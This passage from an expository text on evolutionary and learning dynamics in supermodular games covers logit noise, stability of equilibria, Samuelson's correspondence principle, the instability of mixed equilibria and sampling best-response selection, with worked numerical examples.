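| 0.1 | 0.005%, 31%, almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 6%, 19%, 99.9% |
| 0.35 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 51% |

The lowest two equilibria move towards each other as η rises. They meet at d ≈ 12% when η is about 0.32 and disappear above that level. So if everyone starts on strategy 1, the population settles with 6% on strategy 2 when η = 0.3, but with 99.7% when η = 0.35. At the higher noise level, enough agents try strategy 2 by chance to make it worthwhile for the others.

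Noise does not always improve the outcome. At η = 1, a fifth of the population uses the worse standard in the only equilibrium, and at η = 10, choices are close to random.

Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove that both ends of this pattern hold in general. If the noise η is high enough, any population game, supermodular or not, has exactly one logit equilibrium, and every solution converges to it exponentially. This happens because choice probabilities respond to payoffs at a rate proportional to 1/η, so when η is large, the response is weak enough that the distance between any two solutions shrinks.

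For low noise, Cianfanelli and Como consider strict Nash equilibria, in which any agent who switched alone would do worse. When the noise is low enough, there is an asymptotically stable logit equilibrium near each strict equilibrium, and it approaches the strict equilibrium as η goes to zero. A game with several strict equilibria must therefore lose stable logit equilibria as the noise increases, as the game of technical standards does at 0.32.

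High noise also stops cycles in games that are not supermodular. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 1 and a loss of 2, exact best responses keep cycling, but under the logit dynamic small deviations from equal shares die out once the noise level η is above 1/6.

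## Which equilibria are stable, and under which dynamics

The almost-global theorem for noisy best responses guarantees that a population settles at some equilibrium, but the starting state determines which one. Some equilibria of a supermodular game attract the states around them, while others repel almost every nearby state.

### An S-shaped best response

Suppose two players choose efforts x and y between 0 and 10. The first earns x·g(y) − x²/2 and the second earns y·g(x) − y²/2, where

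g(y) = 5 + 1.25(y − 5) − (y − 5)³/64.

Each player's best response to an effort y is g(y), an S-shaped curve that rises from about 0.7 to 9.3, so the game is supermodular. Since g(y) = y at 1, 5 and 9, the equilibria are (1, 1), (5, 5) and (9, 9). Unequal efforts can't be an equilibrium, because the player with the lower effort would face the higher effort and so have the higher best response.

Let each effort move gradually towards the best response, so that ẋ = g(y) − x and ẏ = g(x) − y. Close to an equilibrium, a small deviation of a by one player and b by the other changes at the rates

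ȧ = g′b − a and ḃ = g′a − b,

where g′ is the slope of g at the equilibrium. If the deviations are equal, both grow at the rate −1 + g′. If they are opposite, both grow at the rate −1 − g′, which is always negative. These two rates are the eigenvalues of the linearised system, so the equilibrium is stable if g′ is below 1 and unstable if g′ is above 1.

| Equilibrium effort | Slope g′ | Growth rate, equal deviations | Growth rate, opposite deviations | Payoff to each player |
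|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −2.25 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 40.5 |

The middle equilibrium attracts only pairs of efforts that add up to exactly 10. If the sum is higher, both players end up at 9, and if it is lower, both end up at 1. For example, the players reach (9, 9) from (8, 3) and (1, 1) from (8, 1).

An equilibrium is stable when g′ < 1 and unstable when g′ > 1, even if the players adjust at different speeds or best respond in simultaneous rounds. In the Cournot game with four firms, by contrast, gradual adjustment reaches the equilibrium but simultaneous rounds do not.

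The process does affect where play goes when it starts further from an equilibrium. In simultaneous rounds, play that starts at (8, 3) approaches an endless alternation between (1, 9) and (9, 1). It converges to neither outer equilibrium, although both are stable under this process too.

### Stability and the effect of a policy

Suppose a subsidy of τ per unit of effort raises both best responses by τ. An equilibrium then satisfies x = g(x) + τ, so x changes at the rate 1/(1 − g′) as τ rises. This rate is 2 at the outer equilibria and −4 at the middle one, so a subsidy of 0.1 moves the equilibria from 1, 5 and 9 to about 1.2, 4.6 and 9.2. At the outer equilibria, which are stable, effort rises by twice the direct effect because each player also responds to the other's increase. Vives derives the same multiplier for a large population whose members respond to average effort.

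Paul Samuelson proposed in the 1940s that an equilibrium's stability helps determine the effects of policy, and called this the correspondence principle. In a single market where the price rises whenever demand exceeds supply, an increase in demand raises the price at a stable equilibrium and lowers it at an unstable one. With many markets, stability alone rarely determines the direction of change. McLennan (2016) notes in *The Index +1 Principle* that Samuelson's concrete examples all have few dimensions.

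Let M be the matrix of best-response slopes at an equilibrium of a game of any size. A small change in incentives moves the equilibrium by (I − M)⁻¹ times its direct effect on best responses. If the spectral radius of M is below 1, which makes the equilibrium stable, this inverse equals I + M + M² + …. Under strategic complementarity no entry of M is negative, so no entry of the sum is either. A small added incentive to raise one variable therefore never lowers the equilibrium value of another.

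Conversely, Vives and Vravosinos report that Federico Echenique proved in 2002 that an equilibrium is unstable if it varies continuously with a parameter that favours higher strategies but does not rise with that parameter. If players are at the old equilibrium when the parameter rises slightly, their best responses become at least as high as their current strategies, so repeated best responses never take them below where they started. They can therefore reach a new equilibrium only if it is at or above the old one, however close it is. In the example, players who start at 5 when the subsidy arrives climb to 9.2 instead of falling to 4.6.

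Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, also proves a partial converse, that equilibria which rise with the parameter are stable under extra regularity conditions.

A supermodular game need not have an asymptotically stable equilibrium. If each player wants to match the other's effort exactly, every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and after a small push the players settle at a neighbouring equilibrium instead of returning. Barthel and Hoffman (2021), in *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games*, prove that a locally stable equilibrium exists under very general conditions, without assuming that payoffs have derivatives. Under slightly stronger conditions, a game with two equilibria has exactly one that is locally stable. The earlier search game, where the best response to x is √x, is an example. Any positive efforts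 lead to (1, 1), so (0, 0) is unstable.

### Why mixed equilibria are unstable

Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* that if payoffs have strictly increasing differences, every equilibrium in which at least two players randomise is unstable under a broad class of learning rules. The result allows any number of players and infinitely many strategies. It gives economists who study price competition a reason to consider only pure equilibria, as they usually do.

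The theorem makes two assumptions about learning:

- Players are myopic, so they best respond to their current beliefs and do not try to influence what others will do later.
- Beliefs are weakly monotone. If a player sees only choices at least as high as everything they had thought possible, their beliefs do not shift downwards.

Best responses to the previous round meet the second condition, as do the beliefs in fictitious play. Bayesian updating also meets it if a player can rank the strategies that opponents might be using from lower to higher.

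In the mixed equilibrium of the game of technical standards, each player chooses strategy 2 with probability 1/3. Suppose each player instead believes that the other will choose it with probability 0.34. Strategy 2 then earns 0.68 and strategy 1 earns 0.66, so both choose strategy 2. Seeing this, each becomes more confident that the other will choose strategy 2, and they never return to the mixed equilibrium.

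The general proof follows the same steps. At a mixed equilibrium, each player has several best responses. Let h be the profile of everyone's highest best responses, and shift all beliefs slightly towards h. Because differences are strictly increasing, a strategy that tied with a lower one now does strictly better, so every best response to the new beliefs is at least as high as h. Players therefore see only choices at least as high as any they had thought possible, so their beliefs do not fall. The same argument applies in every later round.

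Learning can still converge to a mixed equilibrium from some nearby beliefs. This happens in fictitious play when the players mismatch forever. One player's belief is always too high and the other's too low, like the opposite deviations that shrink in the S-shaped example. But by the theorem, there are other beliefs arbitrarily close to the equilibrium from which learning never returns to it.

One objection is that nobody needs to randomise. John Harsanyi showed that private differences in payoffs can produce a mixed equilibrium's frequencies even when every player has a definite best choice. Suppose that in the game of technical standards each player gets a private bonus from strategy 2, drawn evenly from the range −2w/3 to w/3. A player who expects the other to choose strategy 2 with probability d gains 3d − 1 plus the bonus by choosing it. For d close to 1/3, the player therefore chooses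 it with probability

1/3 + 3(d − 1/3)/w.

At d = 1/3 this equals 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. The slope is 3/w, so by the earlier test the equilibrium is stable only if w is above 3. The largest payoff in the original game is 2, so private differences would have to be larger than the payoffs.

Echenique and Edlin prove a related result for finite games. For any given error in beliefs, learning does not lead players back to the equilibrium if the private differences in their payoffs are small enough. Vincent Crawford had shown earlier that mixed equilibria are unstable in every finite game when players gradually adjust their probabilities towards higher payoffs. His argument requires players to be exactly indifferent, and some of the equilibria it covers become stable once players' payoffs differ privately.

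### A test that covers many dynamics

McLennan describes a stability test based on the fixed point index, which is +1 or −1 at a typical equilibrium. The test does not require a particular model of learning. For a smooth best-response function with slope matrix M, the index is the sign of the determinant of I − M. In the S-shaped example the determinant is 1 − g′², so the index is +1 at the outer equilibria and −1 at the middle one. The indices of all the equilibria add up to +1.

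Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003 that in a finite game, an isolated equilibrium can be stable under a "natural" process only if its index is +1, though an index of +1 does not guarantee stability. A process is natural if no player's mixed strategy moves in a direction that lowers that player's payoff, and if the process rests exactly at the Nash equilibria. In the game of technical standards, the best response is constant near each pure equilibrium, so both have an index of +1. The mixed equilibrium must then have an index of −1, so no natural process makes it stable.

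McLennan finds support for the test in an experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker, in which subjects played Cournot duopolies for 30 periods with randomly changing partners. A Cournot duopoly is supermodular if the order of one firm's quantities is reversed. One version had two equilibria in which only one firm produced, each with an index of +1, and a third in which both firms produced, with an index of −1. Play generally converged to an equilibrium, but never to the one in which both firms produced.

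### Imitation and other ways of revising

Best-response models assume that people who revise their strategies can identify the best one. Three other widely used dynamics assume different behaviour. Let F̄ be the average payoff in the population, and let [z]₊ = max(z, 0).

- Under the replicator dynamic, ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄). It can represent people who copy more successful strategies, so a strategy nobody uses never appears.
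- Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, ẋᵢ = [Fᵢ − F̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ[Fⱼ − F̄]₊. People adopt strategies that earn more than the average, including unused ones.
- Under the Smith dynamic, ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. People compare their own strategy with another and switch at a rate proportional to the gain.

Strict equilibria are locally stable under all three dynamics, as Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015) note in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*. If every strategy has some users at the start, the replicator dynamic also eliminates all strategies that repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies would remove. It therefore leads to the equilibrium in a finite supermodular game with a unique pure equilibrium.

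This argument does not extend to the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2011 that under a large class of dynamics, including these two, a strictly dominated strategy survives in some games.

The proof of almost-global convergence does not carry over either, because it requires a higher state to stay higher. Suppose strategies 1, 2 and 3 always pay 0, 1 and 2. The game is supermodular because the payoff differences between strategies never change. The state y = (0, 0.9, 0.1) is higher than x = (0.9, 0, 0.1), and both have the same share on strategy 3.

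| Dynamic | Growth of the share on strategy 3 at x | At y |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Replicator | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Smith | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Under the last three dynamics, the share of people on strategy 3 becomes larger in the lower population than in the higher one. People on strategy 1 gain more by moving to strategy 3 than people on strategy 2 do, and they lower the average payoff with which strategy 3 is compared. This effect does not arise under exact or noisy best responses, because the new choice depends only on the payoffs.

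When each population has only two strategies, all three dynamics preserve the order. The share on strategy 2 rises when that strategy earns more than strategy 1 and falls when it earns less, and a larger share on strategy 2 in the other populations can only increase its payoff advantage.

For some larger games, a potential function gives another way to prove convergence. The minimum-effort game is also a potential game, and its potential rises under each of these dynamics until the population comes to rest, so the population cannot cycle. For supermodular games in general, the failure of the order argument does not show whether the dynamics converge or cycle.

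### Responding to a small sample

Under most of these dynamics, every strict equilibrium is stable, so a game with several strict equilibria has several possible outcomes. Oyama and colleagues study a process that often selects just one. Each agent who revises observes the choices of k random members of the population and best responds to that sample.

In the game of technical standards, strategy 2 is the best response when more than a third of the observed people use it. An agent who sees two people therefore chooses strategy 2 unless both use strategy 1. If a share d of the population uses strategy 2, an agent chooses it with probability 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d², which exceeds d for 0 < d < 1. Strategy 2 therefore spreads to the whole population from any positive share, even though everyone using strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium. With samples of four, an agent chooses strategy 2 only after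 seeing at least two people use it, so it spreads to the whole population only if its initial share is above about 23%.

A strategy is p-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least a share p of the population uses it. Oyama and colleagues prove the general result that, with samples of size k, a 1/k-dominant strategy takes over from any state in which it has some users. This holds even if only some revising agents see exactly k people, however many the others see. For k = 2, more than about two thirds is enough, and for k = 4, about 37% is enough.

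A strategy can also take over in stages. Peyton Young's three-strategy game has the following payoffs.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays 1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player plays 2** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Player plays 3** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

This game is not supermodular. The gain from moving from strategy 1 to strategy 2 is −1, 7 and 5 against the three strategies, so it falls at the last step. Reordering the strategies does not make the game supermodular. All three pure equilibria are strict, and under the best response dynamic each attracts a sizeable region of states.

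With samples of two, the best responses are as follows.

| Sample | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

An agent chooses strategy 1 only if both people they observe use it, so its share changes at the rate x₁² − x₁ and dies out. The share using strategy 3 changes at the rate x₃² + 2x₂x₃ − x₃ = x₃(x₂ − x₁). This share falls while strategy 1 is more common than strategy 2, but later it recovers and strategy 3 takes over. Strategy 3 is iterated ½-dominant because strategy 1 drops out when at least half the population uses 2 or 3, and strategy 3 is ½-dominant in the game that remains. Oyama and colleagues prove that an iterated 1/k-dominant strategy attracts almost every starting state.

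In Young's game, models in which players make rare mistakes instead select strategy 2 in the very long run. These models can take an extremely long time to move from one equilibrium to another, whereas sampling reaches its outcome quickly.

Oyama and colleagues prove a converse for supermodular games. If every agent samples at least k people, enough agents sample exactly k, and the average sample size is finite, then a pure equilibrium attracts almost every state if and only if it is iterated 1/k-dominant. *Characterizing robust solutions in monotone games* (Barthel, Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2022) shows how to find p-dominant strategies in games with complements or substitutes by solving for the pure equilibria of an auxiliary game.

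### Stable equilibria that are worse for everyone

The selected equilibrium need not be the best one. For example, Oyama and colleagues study a supermodular game in which people choose between two languages or pay a cost c to be bilingual. With k = 2 and one choice of the remaining parameter, the payoffs are:

| | Opponent uses A | Opponent is bilingual | Opponent uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use A** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
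| **Be bilingual** | 2 − c | 2 − c | 1.2 − c |
| **Use B** | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Everyone earns 2 if all use language A and 1.2 if all use language B. With samples of two, the cost of being bilingual determines the outcome:

- If c is below 0.4, almost every starting state leads to A. Bilingual people displace users of B, and then A displaces the bilinguals, who are paying a cost they no longer need.
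- If c is above 0.5, almost every starting state leads to B, because B is the safer choice when an agent sees one user of each language.
- For costs in between, both states are stable, apart from cases with ties.

Gradual best responses can also leave players at the worse equilibrium. In the S-shaped example, each player earns 0.5 when both choose 1 and 40.5 when both choose 9, but neither gains by raising effort alone from 1. Because the low equilibrium is stable, players also return to it after a small joint increase.

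A large enough temporary subsidy can move the players permanently to a higher equilibrium. Any subsidy above about 0.385 per unit of effort removes the two lower equilibria. With a subsidy of 0.5, efforts that start at 1 climb towards about 9.8. Once both efforts are above 5, the government can withdraw the subsidy and they will still reach 9.
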